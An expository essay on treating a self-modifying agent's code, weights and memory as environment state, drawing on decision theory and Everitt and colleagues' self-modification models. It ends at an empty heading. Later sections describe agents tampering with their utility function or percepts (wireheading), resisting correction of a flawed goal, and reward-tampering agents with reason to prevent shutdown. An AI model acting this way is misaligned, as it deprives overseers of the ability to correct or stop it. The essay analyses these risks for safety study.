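# Treating an agent's own code or weights as part of the environment state

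## Agents, states and return in ordinary decision models

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change its own instructions. The simplest case is a program that can write to the disk where its own file is stored. Suppose it overwrites that file with a new version and restarts from it. The program can restore the old version with a single copy command if there is a backup in another directory. If no copy remains on the disk, only an operator with a copy elsewhere could restore it.

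Decision theory and reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from reward by trial and error) have a well-developed vocabulary for questions about returning to an earlier state. It was developed for agents, such as warehouse robots, that act on something other than themselves. Models in which an agent can act on its own code are built mostly from the parts of these ordinary models.

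### Decision processes and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the process has five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function, which attaches a number to each transition;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

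"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. The discount can also be read as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the process enters an "end" state where nothing further happens. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) use this second reading in their proofs in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*.

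A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy at s is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

No paper supplies the following example, a mowing robot with three states and two actions, but it is small enough to check by hand.

| State | Action | Next state |
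|---|---|---|
| Shed | stay | Shed |
| Shed | drive | Lawn |
| Lawn | stay | Lawn |
| Lawn | drive | Shed with probability 0.9, Pond with probability 0.1 |
| Pond | either | Pond |

The mower earns one point for each step that it begins on the lawn, and γ is 0.9. Under the commuter policy, it drives between the lawn and the shed whenever it can. Under the camper policy, it drives out once and then stays on the lawn. Starting from the lawn, the camper's value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The commuter gets back to the lawn two steps later with probability 0.9, and the discount over those steps is 0.9², so its value v satisfies v = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9² × v and is about 3.7. The camper has a much higher value, yet it never returns to the shed. A policy's high value is therefore no evidence about whether it returns to earlier states.

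Once somebody fixes the policy, no choices remain. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe the result as a Markov chain with rewards attached, a Markov chain being a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities and no decisions. To get the chain, average the transition probabilities over the actions that the policy might take:

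P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The same garden gives the commuter and the camper chains with different long-run behaviour. The commuter's chain goes from Shed to Lawn with certainty and from Lawn to Shed with probability 0.9. The commuter's chance of surviving ten drives home is therefore 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and if it runs for ever it is certain to end in the pond. The camper's chain goes from Shed to Lawn and stops there.

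### Agents that act on histories

Much of the formal work on self-modification uses a more general model without states. As *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes it, the agent sends an action a_t to the environment at each time step t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which is what the agent observes. The history is the sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… so far. A policy determines the next action from the history. A belief gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken. The value of a policy after some history is the discounted utility that the agent expects, according to its own belief, if every later action is chosen by that policy.

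This setting does not make the Markov assumption or assume that any situation can recur. Strictly speaking, no situation does recur, because the history only grows. Return in such a model must therefore mean something coarser than repeating the same history, such as the program's file having the same contents as before.

A policy over histories can also include a learning process. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how good each action is and revises those estimates after every reward, can choose different actions in the same state at different times. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as a change of policy, because the whole procedure, including the revisions, is a single rule from histories to actions that the agent follows throughout.

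The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) defined in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by combining sequential decision theory with a universal method of prediction. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, discards those inconsistent with the history, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, so it serves as a theoretical standard for other agents.

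### Reachable, communicating, absorbing

A state s′ is reachable from s if some policy gives a positive probability of getting from s to s′. The shed is reachable from the lawn, since driving gets the mower there nine times in ten. No other state is reachable from the pond. A state that the process never leaves once it enters, such as the pond, is absorbing. A decision process is communicating if every state is reachable from every other under some policy, which may be different for each pair of states. The mower's garden is not communicating, and the pond is the only reason.

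Requiring only a positive probability of reaching a state is a weak condition in the garden, where no policy brings the mower home from the lawn with probability above 0.9. In a finite communicating process, however, it guarantees that a suitable policy eventually reaches the state with probability 1, because a failed attempt always leaves the agent somewhere from which it can try again. If a fence round the pond keeps the mower on the lawn after a failed drive home, the mower reaches the shed in 1/0.9, or about 1.1, steps on average.

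Theorists measure this with the diameter of the process:

D = max over pairs (s, s′) of [min over π of the expected number of steps from s to s′]

The diameter is the length of the longest journey between two states when the agent uses the best policy for each journey. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, a 2025 paper on learning guarantees, states that the diameter is finite exactly when the process is communicating. It is about 1.1 for the fenced garden and infinite when the pond is open.

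Papers use these terms differently, which can mislead readers. Moldovan and Abbeel write "ergodic" for what most others call communicating. Baumann and colleagues reserve "ergodic" for a stricter property, that every deterministic policy produces a chain with a single recurrent class. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain keeps revisiting and never leaves. The fenced garden is communicating but not ergodic in this stricter sense, because a mower whose policy is to stay put in every state remains wherever it began.

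The stricter property does not guarantee return under every policy, even though it applies to every policy. Deleting the "stay" action in the shed gives every policy in the fenced garden a single recurrent class, but the camper still never goes home, because its one recurrent class is the lawn. The lawn is absorbing in the camper's chain but not in the decision process, where driving off it remains an available action.

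### Why learning by trial needs a way back

A learner that starts out ignorant has to try things and will make some mistakes. Safe exploration, the branch of reinforcement learning that deals with this, starts from the observation that most learning methods assume the agent will survive its mistakes. Moldovan and Abbeel explain that the guarantees for these methods usually rely on the algorithm favouring what it has rarely visited. R-MAX, for example, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition that it does not yet know well. This is sound in a communicating process, since the agent can always come back and use what it has learned. In the unfenced garden, the bonus would draw the mower into the pond because it had never been there. Moldovan and Abbeel's own example is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover by itself after a crash. They argue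 that most physical systems would break before they had explored very much.

Averages can hide the problem. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better per trip, averaging about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, earning about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points. These lifetime totals are calculated from their figures.

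Even a cleverer learner would need something in place of the assumption. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a process they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can only tell which is which by trying one, so nothing can guarantee it a good result.

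They argue that nearly all of learning theory avoids the problem by assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that any error is recoverable. Some work assumes that the process is communicating, or that someone periodically resets the agent to its starting state. Other work makes the assumption less obviously, by comparing the learner with the best policy only in the states the learner actually reaches. An agent that has entered Hell then scores perfectly from that point on, because every action there is equally good. They instead drop the assumption and let the agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations.

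The communicating assumption remains common in current theorems. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, a 2022 paper on learning across tasks, is unusually explicit that it makes this assumption so that recovery from a single wrong action is always possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also make it in a more prominent paper, *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent can carry out long sequences of sub-goals with a failure rate close enough to the best achievable, then its policy contains an approximate model of the environment's transition probabilities, and they give a procedure for extracting it. Their first assumption is that the environment is finite, communicating and stationary (its transition probabilities do not change over time), and they correctly call these assumptions standard.

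This assumption is reasonable, since "Heaven or Hell" shows that a theorist has to assume something, and the assumption is true in a simulator with a reset button. But a theorem that relies on it does not automatically apply to an agent that can permanently damage itself.

### The agent outside its world

All these definitions keep the policy out of the state. The garden has the same transition probabilities whichever program drives the mower, which makes it possible to compare the commuter with the camper. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this separation in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and learns about it only through the screen. Because he is not part of the game, he can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible thing.

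AIXI is in Alexei's position. Its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

Real machines lack this protection. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer, which changes its future policy just as a deliberate edit would. Orseau and Ring (2012) go further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, where the environment performs all of the agent's computations.

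Adding the contents of the program's file to the state, and overwriting the file to the actions, is not enough to determine whether the old state can be reached from the new one, because reachability is defined "under some policy". It requires only that a suitable policy exist, and the diameter uses the best policy for each pair of start and end states. This is harmless in the garden. If the camper is sitting on the lawn and its owner wants it back in the shed, the owner can load the commuter's program without changing the lawn or the shed. The definition doesn't mention the owner, but something outside the garden has to choose the policy.

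Suppose the mower can replace its own program. It starts in the fenced garden running the commuter policy and, while on the lawn, overwrites it with the camper policy. The garden is still communicating, its diameter is still about 1.1, and the commuter policy would still bring the mower home almost at once. But the mower will not run that policy again, because it now runs the camper policy, which keeps it on the lawn.

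The program on the disk is in the same position. The disk may hold a backup, and the command to restore it may be among the available actions, so by the ordinary definition the old file is reachable in one step. But the new file now determines which commands the program issues, and it may contain no instruction to restore the backup.

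## Deciding which parts of the agent belong in the state

To judge whether the program on the disk can recover its old file, a modeller has to include the file's contents in the state. Let x be the state of the outside world and c the agent's current code, meaning its program, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or both. The pair (x, c) is the augmented state. The mower in the fenced garden is either in the shed or on the lawn, and it runs either the commuter or the camper program, so it has four augmented states. An observer could not tell (lawn, commuter) from (lawn, camper), but the mower returns to the shed only from the first.

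A running program is more than its file, though. It also has data in working memory, a machine to run on and perhaps a backup in another directory. The modeller has to decide which of these belong in the state before asking what the agent can undo, because a bad choice can change the answer.

### Who can read and write each part

The table gives the usual position for a program on an ordinary computer.

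| Part of the agent | What can read it | What can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Program or weights | The machine that runs them; the agent, if it can open its own file | The agent, if it has write access; a training process; an operator; a hardware fault |
| Working memory and saved notes | The agent | The agent; the environment, through new inputs; anyone with access to the machine |
| Utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) | The part of the agent that compares actions | Anyone who can edit the program; where the rule is implicit in the weights, anyone who can change those |
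| Beliefs | The agent, when it makes predictions | New observations; anyone who can edit the memory behind the beliefs |
| Interpreter and hardware | An operator; the agent, in part | An operator; wear and accidents; the agent, if it can install software |
| Stored copies | Anyone with access to the place that holds them | Often the same people and programs, which may include the agent |

The modeller can leave a part of the agent out of the state if nothing can write to it, because it never changes and can be built into the transition probabilities. The modeller can also leave out a part that nothing will read again, because it can't affect later events. Everything else belongs in the state. The start-up instructions burned into a chip at the factory can usually stay out, and so can a log file that nobody opens. This rule doesn't come from a paper, but it is convenient for going through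 the list.

However, "nothing can write it" is a strong claim, because it rules out changes made by accident or by other people, as well as by the agent. The interpreter, the program that runs the file, is easy to overlook. If an operator upgrades the interpreter while a new version of the file is in use, restoring the old file may not restore the old behaviour.

### The sufficiency test

A state is sufficient if two systems in the same augmented state always have the same distribution over futures, however they got there. Writing z for the pair (x, c), the condition is

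P(z_{t+1}, z_{t+2}, … | z_t) = P(z_{t+1}, z_{t+2}, … | z_t and anything else about the past)

If an outsider may intervene later, the comparison must use the same interventions for both systems. Because the test compares probabilities, an agent that chooses by coin toss can pass even if it acts differently on different days.

The complete history always passes, but no history ever recurs, so the modeller wants a shorter summary that still passes. The best-known one comes from partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent receives only a signal about the state of the world, such as a noisy position reading. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) explains that the agent can replace its history with a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible world state, without losing anything it needs to choose actions. If an agent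 acts on its beliefs and updates them one observation at a time, a modeller who includes the beliefs in the state can leave out the old observations.

The agent's own view of its situation may fail the test. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which every situation looks the same to the agent, and it earns a reward only for taking actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ in that order. If the agent remembers only its last action, it can't tell whether it has taken a₁ then a₂ or a₃ then a₂, but taking a₃ next earns the reward only in the first case. So x has to be the actual state of the world, including whatever is recorded there about the agent.

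### A return that did not happen

Recording only the weights is the most tempting shortcut. The following example is invented, but it uses the arithmetic of a common training method.

A mower's program has a single weight w. On the lawn, the mower drives home if w is positive and otherwise stays. The program also keeps a running total of recent adjustments, the momentum m. At each training step it updates both numbers, using a quantity g that measures how hard the latest data push the weight downwards:

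m ← 0.9m + g

w ← w − 0.1m

At the start, w = 1 and m = 0. Somebody then trains the mower on new data, which drives w below zero and leaves m at 5. To undo this, the operator reloads the saved weight, w = 1, but the save file did not include m, so m is still 5. Even if the data no longer push the weight either way (g = 0), the leftover momentum takes w to 0.55, 0.145 and about −0.22 over the next three training steps, and toward −3.5 in the long run. The mower therefore stops going home after the third step and does not resume.

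A modeller who recorded only the mower's location and w would have counted the reload as a return to the original state. But the original mower, with w = 1 and m = 0, would have kept driving home indefinitely under the same data. The reloaded mower has the same recorded state but a different future, so the recorded state fails the test. It omits the optimiser state, which consists of the numbers, such as m, that a training method carries from one step to the next.

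Saved notes can cause the same error even without training. If the mower's notes contain "shed locked", it may stay on the lawn even with its original weights. In agents built around a language model with frozen weights, the notes and surrounding software may be the only parts that change.

A lost backup is harder to notice because it makes no difference until somebody needs it. Suppose two disks run the same program, but only one still holds a backup. If both programs replace themselves with a version that looks for the backup and restores it, only the one with the backup will succeed. A model that omits the backup represents both disks as the same state, so it must give them the same return probability. If half of all such disks had kept their backups, the best single estimate would be 0.5, but the actual probability would be 1 for disks with a backup and 0 for the rest.

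The test requires only that x and c together be sufficient, so the modeller can put momentum, notes and backups in either one. The choice matters if return is defined as "c is the same as before", because that definition leaves out anything in x.

### Memory in the state, program outside it

The oldest of the relevant constructions puts the agent's memory into the state and leaves its program out. A finite-state controller is an agent with a finite set of internal states, a rule for choosing actions and a rule for updating the internal state. Once someone fixes both rules, the world and the controller together form a Markov chain. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) gives its transition probabilities, here in slightly different notation:

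P(s′, m′ | s, m) = Σ_a π(a | m) · P(s′ | s, a) · U(m′ | m, o′, a)

The three factors follow the order of events. The controller draws an action a from a distribution that depends on its memory m, the world moves from s to s′, and the controller draws its new memory m′ given the old memory, the new observation o′ and the action. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) calls this kind of joint process a "global Markov chain" and notes that it is finite whenever the POMDP has finitely many states.

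Suppose a mower with one bit of memory mows for one step, sets the bit and then drives home. While it is on the lawn, its location alone does not determine its next action, because it mows if the bit is unset and drives home if the bit is set. The state therefore has to include both the location and the bit.

In *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (Aberdeen and Baxter, 2025), a paper that dates from 2002, the agent learns both its rule for choosing actions, with parameters θ, and its rule for updating memory, with parameters φ. The chain's transition matrix, P(θ, φ), depends on these parameters, but they aren't part of the chain's state. A learning step therefore replaces the chain with a different one rather than moving the system to another state. The construction can be used to check whether the agent's memory returns to an earlier setting, but checking whether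 its parameters do would require including θ and φ in the state.

Aberdeen and Baxter also assume that each chain has a unique stationary distribution, so its long-run frequencies are the same whatever the starting pair. This assumption is convenient for learning, but it excludes an agent whose early memory error determines which of two separate sets of states it ends up in.

In these models, only the controller's own rule updates the memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat writing to memory as an action, so at every step the agent chooses one action for the world and another for its memory. In one of their tasks, a force drags the agent down, away from a cookie, until the agent presses a button. The agent cannot see whether the force is on. One bit of memory is enough to keep track, but two standard learning methods could not reliably solve the task when the agent could set that bit freely.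 One reason is that the agent can record "force off" without having pressed the button and then act on the false record. Both methods did better with a memory that can store only observations that occurred.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring keep the agent's code fixed but let the environment supply the agent's entire memory at every step. That memory may be false. A deterministic agent can detect some forgeries by checking the remembered actions against its own policy, since an action it would not have taken shows that the memory was altered.

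This check misses a simple kind of forgery. The environment runs without tampering for, say, ten steps, then deletes the last five from the memory, changes the final remaining observation and repeats the cycle. The check doesn't detect this because every recorded action is still one that the agent would have taken. After about a thousand steps, the memory holds roughly five hundred, and about a hundred forgeries have gone undetected. Orseau and Ring prove that the number of such changes can grow in proportion to time.

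A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. Even with a clock, they argue, the environment can forge a reward-seeking agent's memory infinitely often, because in some environments such an agent settles into predictable behaviour. An agent that always seeks new knowledge would be harder to deceive, since nothing can consistently predict its actions. They argue these points without full proofs and note a gap in the argument about the knowledge-seeking agent. Their proved result already shows that an agent's own log is poor evidence that it has returned to an earlier state.

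Their theorem on random behaviour is also about memory. The environment gives the agent a particular memory, watches which action it takes, and afterwards pays a reward only when the agent does something else. Whenever there is no reward, it hands over the same memory again. A deterministic agent repeats its action and earns nothing for ever. An agent that picks uniformly between two actions earns a reward half the time. (The paper gives the average as 1/|A| for |A| actions, but the construction yields 1 − 1/|A|, which agrees only when there are two.)

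This theorem requires real randomness. Most computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a stored number, the seed, so a modeller must include the seed in the state to predict such a machine exactly. An environment that could read the seed could defeat the agent as easily as it could defeat a deterministic agent.

### The program in the state

The check on recorded actions depends on the agent's code staying the same. Orseau and Ring observe that an agent whose code may have changed cannot tell whether an earlier version of itself would have taken the recorded action. Two other constructions put both the code and the memory into the state.

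The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed as a theoretical design, is a program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its whole storage is one string of bits, s, which changes at each step according to

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Here Env is the state of the environment and F is the fixed operation of the hardware. The string s contains a clock, the latest inputs and outputs, and the software p. At the start, p consists of a program for acting on the world and a proof searcher, which generates and tests short programs that write proofs.

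Schmidhuber specifies the access rights to s in unusual detail. The hardware advances the clock, and the inputs change only after a program has requested new ones. The short proof-writing programs can read any part of s, but they can write only to a scratch area, the current proof and a candidate rewrite. They can extend the proof only through special instructions, so they cannot insert a false theorem. When the last line of a proof is the theorem that running the candidate now has higher utility than leaving p as it is, a checking instruction hands control to the candidate, which may then overwrite almost everything in s, including the proof searcher, but not parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

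If the machine leaves p unchanged, it keeps searching for better rewrites, so it accepts a rewrite only after proving that switching now beats waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber proves that any accepted rewrite is globally optimal in this sense, given the machine's axioms and current utility function. The machine must pass up any improvement that it cannot prove. It can even replace its utility function, but only if doing so scores higher under the current one.

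This does not make a rewrite reversible. The machine clears the scratch area after each trial, but the design has no step that resets p. Schmidhuber notes that if the best course is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The old p is then lost unless the remaining code or the environment holds a copy.

The equation keeps F fixed, but Schmidhuber allows the machine to spend ten years of a hundred-year life building faster hardware. To represent this, a modeller would have to describe the new computer as part of Env or move the hardware into the state.

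An outside modeller can write down all of s, but this is harder for the agent itself. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an agent which modelled its environment in every detail would also have to model itself, and the self-model would need to be as big as the agent. Schmidhuber's answer covers the program text, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself, but it does not fully cover the live contents of storage, some of which change while the machine is reading them.

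In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent with no hardware separate from its world. Their world is a collection of cells that all follow the same local rule and can together carry out any computation. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each square of an infinite grid is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent, called an embedded automaton, is made of such cells. Some receive inputs, some produce outputs, and a finite set Θ holds the agent's internal state, which may include the parameters of a learning program. The world's rule acts as the interpreter, so everything about the agent that can vary is in the cells.

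This construction also makes write access precise. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent with memory acting in a POMDP if the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect Θ during one of its update cycles. An operator who edited the internal cells without going through the input cells would break that condition and the division between agent and environment.

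If Θ consists of n black-or-white cells, it has only 2^n possible settings, so any run of 2^n + 1 updates must visit some setting twice. The automaton can repeat a setting by staying in it, without returning to an earlier one. For example, it might go from setting A to B to C and then stay at C. Even if it did return to A, the rest of the grid might have changed.

### What a larger state costs

Adding k possible codes to a model multiplies the number of states by k. For each action, a full table of transition probabilities has an entry for every pair of states, so it grows by a factor of k². A code of n bits has up to 2^n possible values, so a 1,000-byte file has up to 2^8000, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

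Adding an agent's memory to the state can quickly make exact calculation impractical. One navigation problem in Aberdeen and Baxter has 209 world states and 5 internal states, which makes 1,045 pairs. The time for their exact method grows with the cube of the number of pairs, so doubling the controller's memory states multiplies the work by eight. Their approximation took about 11 per cent of the time on that problem, partly because only 2.4 per cent of the transition probabilities were above zero. Write access also increases the number of actions, because an agent that can set k bits freely has 2^k memory actions to choose from. With four possible moves and ten bits of memory, it has 4,096 combined actions at every step.

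The modeller can often avoid most of this by listing only the codes the system can reach. If an operator only ever loads one of five approved versions, k is 5 however long the files are. This does not work for an agent that can write arbitrary bits to its own file, so in that case the modeller has to group codes together.

Grouping loses information, and Kutay and colleagues show how much reward an agent with limited memory can lose as a result. In their example, an object moves around a ring of positions, and the sensor reports either its position or only how far it has just moved. If the ring has eight positions and the agent has two bits of memory (four memory states), even the best agent loses half of the reward at stake on the steps when a working sensor reports only movement.

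A memory designed for control needs to keep the distinctions that change which action is best. A modeller who wants to know whether the agent's old program will return needs the distinctions that change the probability of that return, and these can be different. For example, whether a backup still exists may never affect which action earns the mower the most points. A memory designed for control could then safely drop that information, even if it determines whether the old program can come back.

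## Models in which the agent chooses its next policy or utility function

The most direct way to put an agent's program into the state is to have each action specify the program that will choose the next action. Everitt and colleagues build two models this way. In the first, the agent chooses its next policy. In the second, it chooses its next utility function, and its next policy is the best one according to that function. In both models, the agent can change itself in any way at any step, and nobody else can change it. This deliberately overstates what a real agent could do, because an agent that makes no harmful changes when every change is available should be no less safe with fewer options.

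### Actions that name a successor

In the policy model, each action has two parts:

a_t = (w_t, p_{t+1})

The world action w_t affects the environment in the usual way. The agent also chooses a name p_{t+1} from a set P, and a fixed function ι converts it into the policy for the next step, π_{t+1} = ι(p_{t+1}). If the names are program texts, ι is the interpreter that runs them. The name of the current policy is the agent's code c, and the history records every name the agent chooses along with the world actions and percepts.

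A mower that can run the commuter or the camper program therefore has four actions in each location, such as (stay, camper) and (stay, commuter). The mower keeps its current program by naming that program again. A policy that always names itself is non-modifying. If P contains only one name, the model reduces to an ordinary agent that can't change its program.

Some policies must lack names, so the agent cannot choose from all policies directly, though that would be simpler. A policy assigns an action to every history, and histories include past choices of successor, so there are at least as many histories as names. If P is the set of names and two or more actions are available after each history, there are at least 2^|P| policies. By Cantor's theorem, 2^|P| is larger than |P| even when P is infinite.

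A modeller can construct a policy that has no name. For each name p, the modeller takes a one-step history in which the agent chose p as its successor, and has the new policy respond to that history with a different action from the one the policy named p would take. The new policy then differs from every named policy on at least one history, so it has no name.

The best policy might not have a name. Everitt and colleagues prove that adding a single name fixes this. They start with a policy that is optimal for the world actions alone, give it a new name, and have it choose that name at every step. They show that this policy remains optimal even though the new name enlarges the set of actions, which could have made some other policy better.

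In the utility model, the second part of the action is the next utility function, u_{t+1}. The agent can still adopt almost any policy, even though its next policy must be optimal for some utility function. Any ordinary policy is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one that policy would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

### Two forecasts of the same change

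To value a modification, an agent has to predict what will happen afterwards. Everitt and colleagues define two probability measures over histories. Both use the agent's belief to predict percepts, but they differ in which policy generates the actions:

- under the realistic measure, the action at step t is π_t(h), the choice of the policy in force at the time;
- under the ignorant measure, it is π_1(h), the choice of the original policy, whatever successors the agent has named since.

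Suppose the mower in the fenced garden is on the lawn, running the camper program, and considers the action (stay, commuter). Under the ignorant forecast, it stays on the lawn for ever, which is worth 10 points. Under the realistic forecast, it drives back and forth from the next step on. With the fence up, a commuter that starts on the lawn and never modifies itself is worth about 5.5 points, so the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.5, or about 6. Both forecasts give (stay, camper) a value of 10, so the mower can identify the change as a mistake only if it uses the realistic forecast.

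### Three ways to value a change

An agent also needs a utility function to score the future, and here it could use either its current one or the one it is about to adopt. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions from these choices. Write h for the present history, h′ for the history one step later, and π for the policy under evaluation. The value of action a is then

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_{t+1}(h′) + γV^π(h′)]

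Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_t(h′) + γV^π(h′)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_t(h′) + γV^{π_{t+1}}(h′)]

The superscript on V is the policy the agent is assumed to follow from the next step on. The ignorant and realistic agents score every future step with their current utility function, u_t, whereas the hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it chooses at that step.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that acts in the forecast | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
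|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Each newly chosen one | Usually the current one | Encourages it | The agent cares only about surviving with its new utility function |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Neutral | The agent damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Current | The chosen successor | Discourages it | The agent resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent. The agent types its moves into a text interface and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function is the latest reward, but a bug in the interface lets it change that function to the constant 1 by typing a certain command. A hedonistic agent types the command, because every future position will then have the highest possible utility. A realistic agent doesn't, because it evaluates future games with its current utility function, and a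 successor with no reason to prefer good moves would win fewer of them. An ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before whether or not it types the command, so it sees no reason to avoid it.

### What the three theorems prove

Theorem 14 shows that a policy for the hedonistic agent is optimal if it always chooses u′, the utility function that gives 1 to every history, whatever world actions it takes. No step can be worth more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and a policy that always chooses u′ attains that total.

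For the mower, the total is 10. In the shed, keeping its utility function and driving out to the lawn is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a hedonistic mower does better by switching to u′, even if it then stays in the shed forever. On the lawn, the camper already expects 10, so switching gains it nothing. The problem comes from scoring the future with the new utility function. Using the realistic forecast would not solve it, since Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for that variant.

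They are less certain how the altered agent would behave. It may not mind being switched off, or it may care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and they don't specify exactly when each would happen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for the second outcome in the related case of an agent that tampers with its reward signal. Such an agent expects to collect reward indefinitely, so it has reason to stop people from switching it off or ending the tampering.

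Theorem 15 shows that two policies have equal ignorant value if they differ only in the successor they select after one particular history. The ignorant agent's forecast does not take the successor into account, and the theorem assumes that policies, beliefs and utilities do not depend on past modifications, so the two predicted futures are the same. An ignorant agent may therefore be optimal by its own calculation and still install a program that wrecks it.

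Theorem 16 is the main result. Suppose that the initial policy π₁ is optimal for the realistic value function. Then at every later step, for every sequence of percepts, the policy in force chooses an action as good as the one π₁ would have chosen, according to the original utility function:

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the present policy acts optimally but names a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, so naming that successor has a strictly lower expected value than naming π₁. This contradicts the assumption that the present policy acts optimally.

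### An earlier proof and its tie-breaking rule

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) had already formalised the argument that a rational agent would not change its goals. His agent's policy also outputs an action and a next policy. According to his Proposition 4, the optimal policy π* always outputs itself as the next policy if the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement.

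The proof is by contradiction. If switching to some other policy π′ were strictly better, then after at least one observation π′ would choose an action and successor worth more than those π* would choose. This contradicts the definition of π* as the policy that chooses the most valuable pair.

Hibbard's proposition depends heavily on the rule about strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that it shows only that a non-modifying optimal policy exists, and that such a policy also exists for ignorant agents. An ignorant mower that keeps its program whenever its options tie will never modify itself, but another, equally optimal by its own calculation, might break ties differently and install a terrible program. Theorem 16 shows that realistic agents are safe however they break ties. Everitt and colleagues also prove that an optimal policy exists, which Hibbard assumes.

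Hibbard addresses an odd consequence of his proposition, that the agent will not replace its method of prediction with a more accurate one. An agent that forecasts with its present model can't discover from those forecasts that another model would predict better. It has to compare models against past observations, which Hibbard treats as part of ordinary learning rather than self-modification.

### How far Theorem 16 reaches

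Theorem 16 guarantees that the agent's behaviour keeps its value, but it does not restrict the code c itself, which can change any number of times as long as each new program acts as well as the original. A realistic mower could install a different program at every step and never restore an old one.

It also holds only on the path that the agent's own choices produce, so a successor may act badly after actions that neither it nor its predecessors would take. As an invented example, suppose the camper is on the lawn and replaces itself with a program that also stays there, but that would remain in the shed forever if its history showed that it had driven off the lawn. The realistic value function rates the two programs equally, because neither would drive off. If an operator then steers the mower to the shed by remote control, it never goes back to work, whereas the original camper would have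 driven straight out again.

Another limit is modification independence, Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the agent's belief and utility function may depend on world actions and percepts but not on which modifications the agent has made. This rules out cases where a new program drains the battery faster, or where a neighbour reads the mower's code and reacts to it. It also prevents the utility function from penalising self-modification. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage because some modifications are useful, such as making the agent compute faster, and it would be hard to write a penalty that spares only those.

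The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent corrupting its percepts. The realistic chess player will not change its utility function to the constant 1, but it might alter the chessboard program to report a win after every move. Everitt and colleagues classify this as wireheading (interference with the evidence or reward that reaches the agent) rather than self-modification.

Finally, the original utility function may be wrong or incomplete. If it contains a mistake, a realistic agent will resist attempts to fix it. If the designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will prefer to modify itself to stop learning. The agent may also remove its own exploration, which usually lowers expected utility in the short run, if it estimates that later gains won't make up for the loss.

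*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, raises a similar concern about learning systems. It describes the agent as a learner whose state includes the family of models it can represent, the rule it uses to update them and the procedure that decides which self-edits to accept. It argues that an edit can improve performance now while destroying the conditions for learning later. A utility function focused on current performance would miss this loss. If edits can enlarge the family of models without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise to new cases.

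### Reward parameters as part of the state

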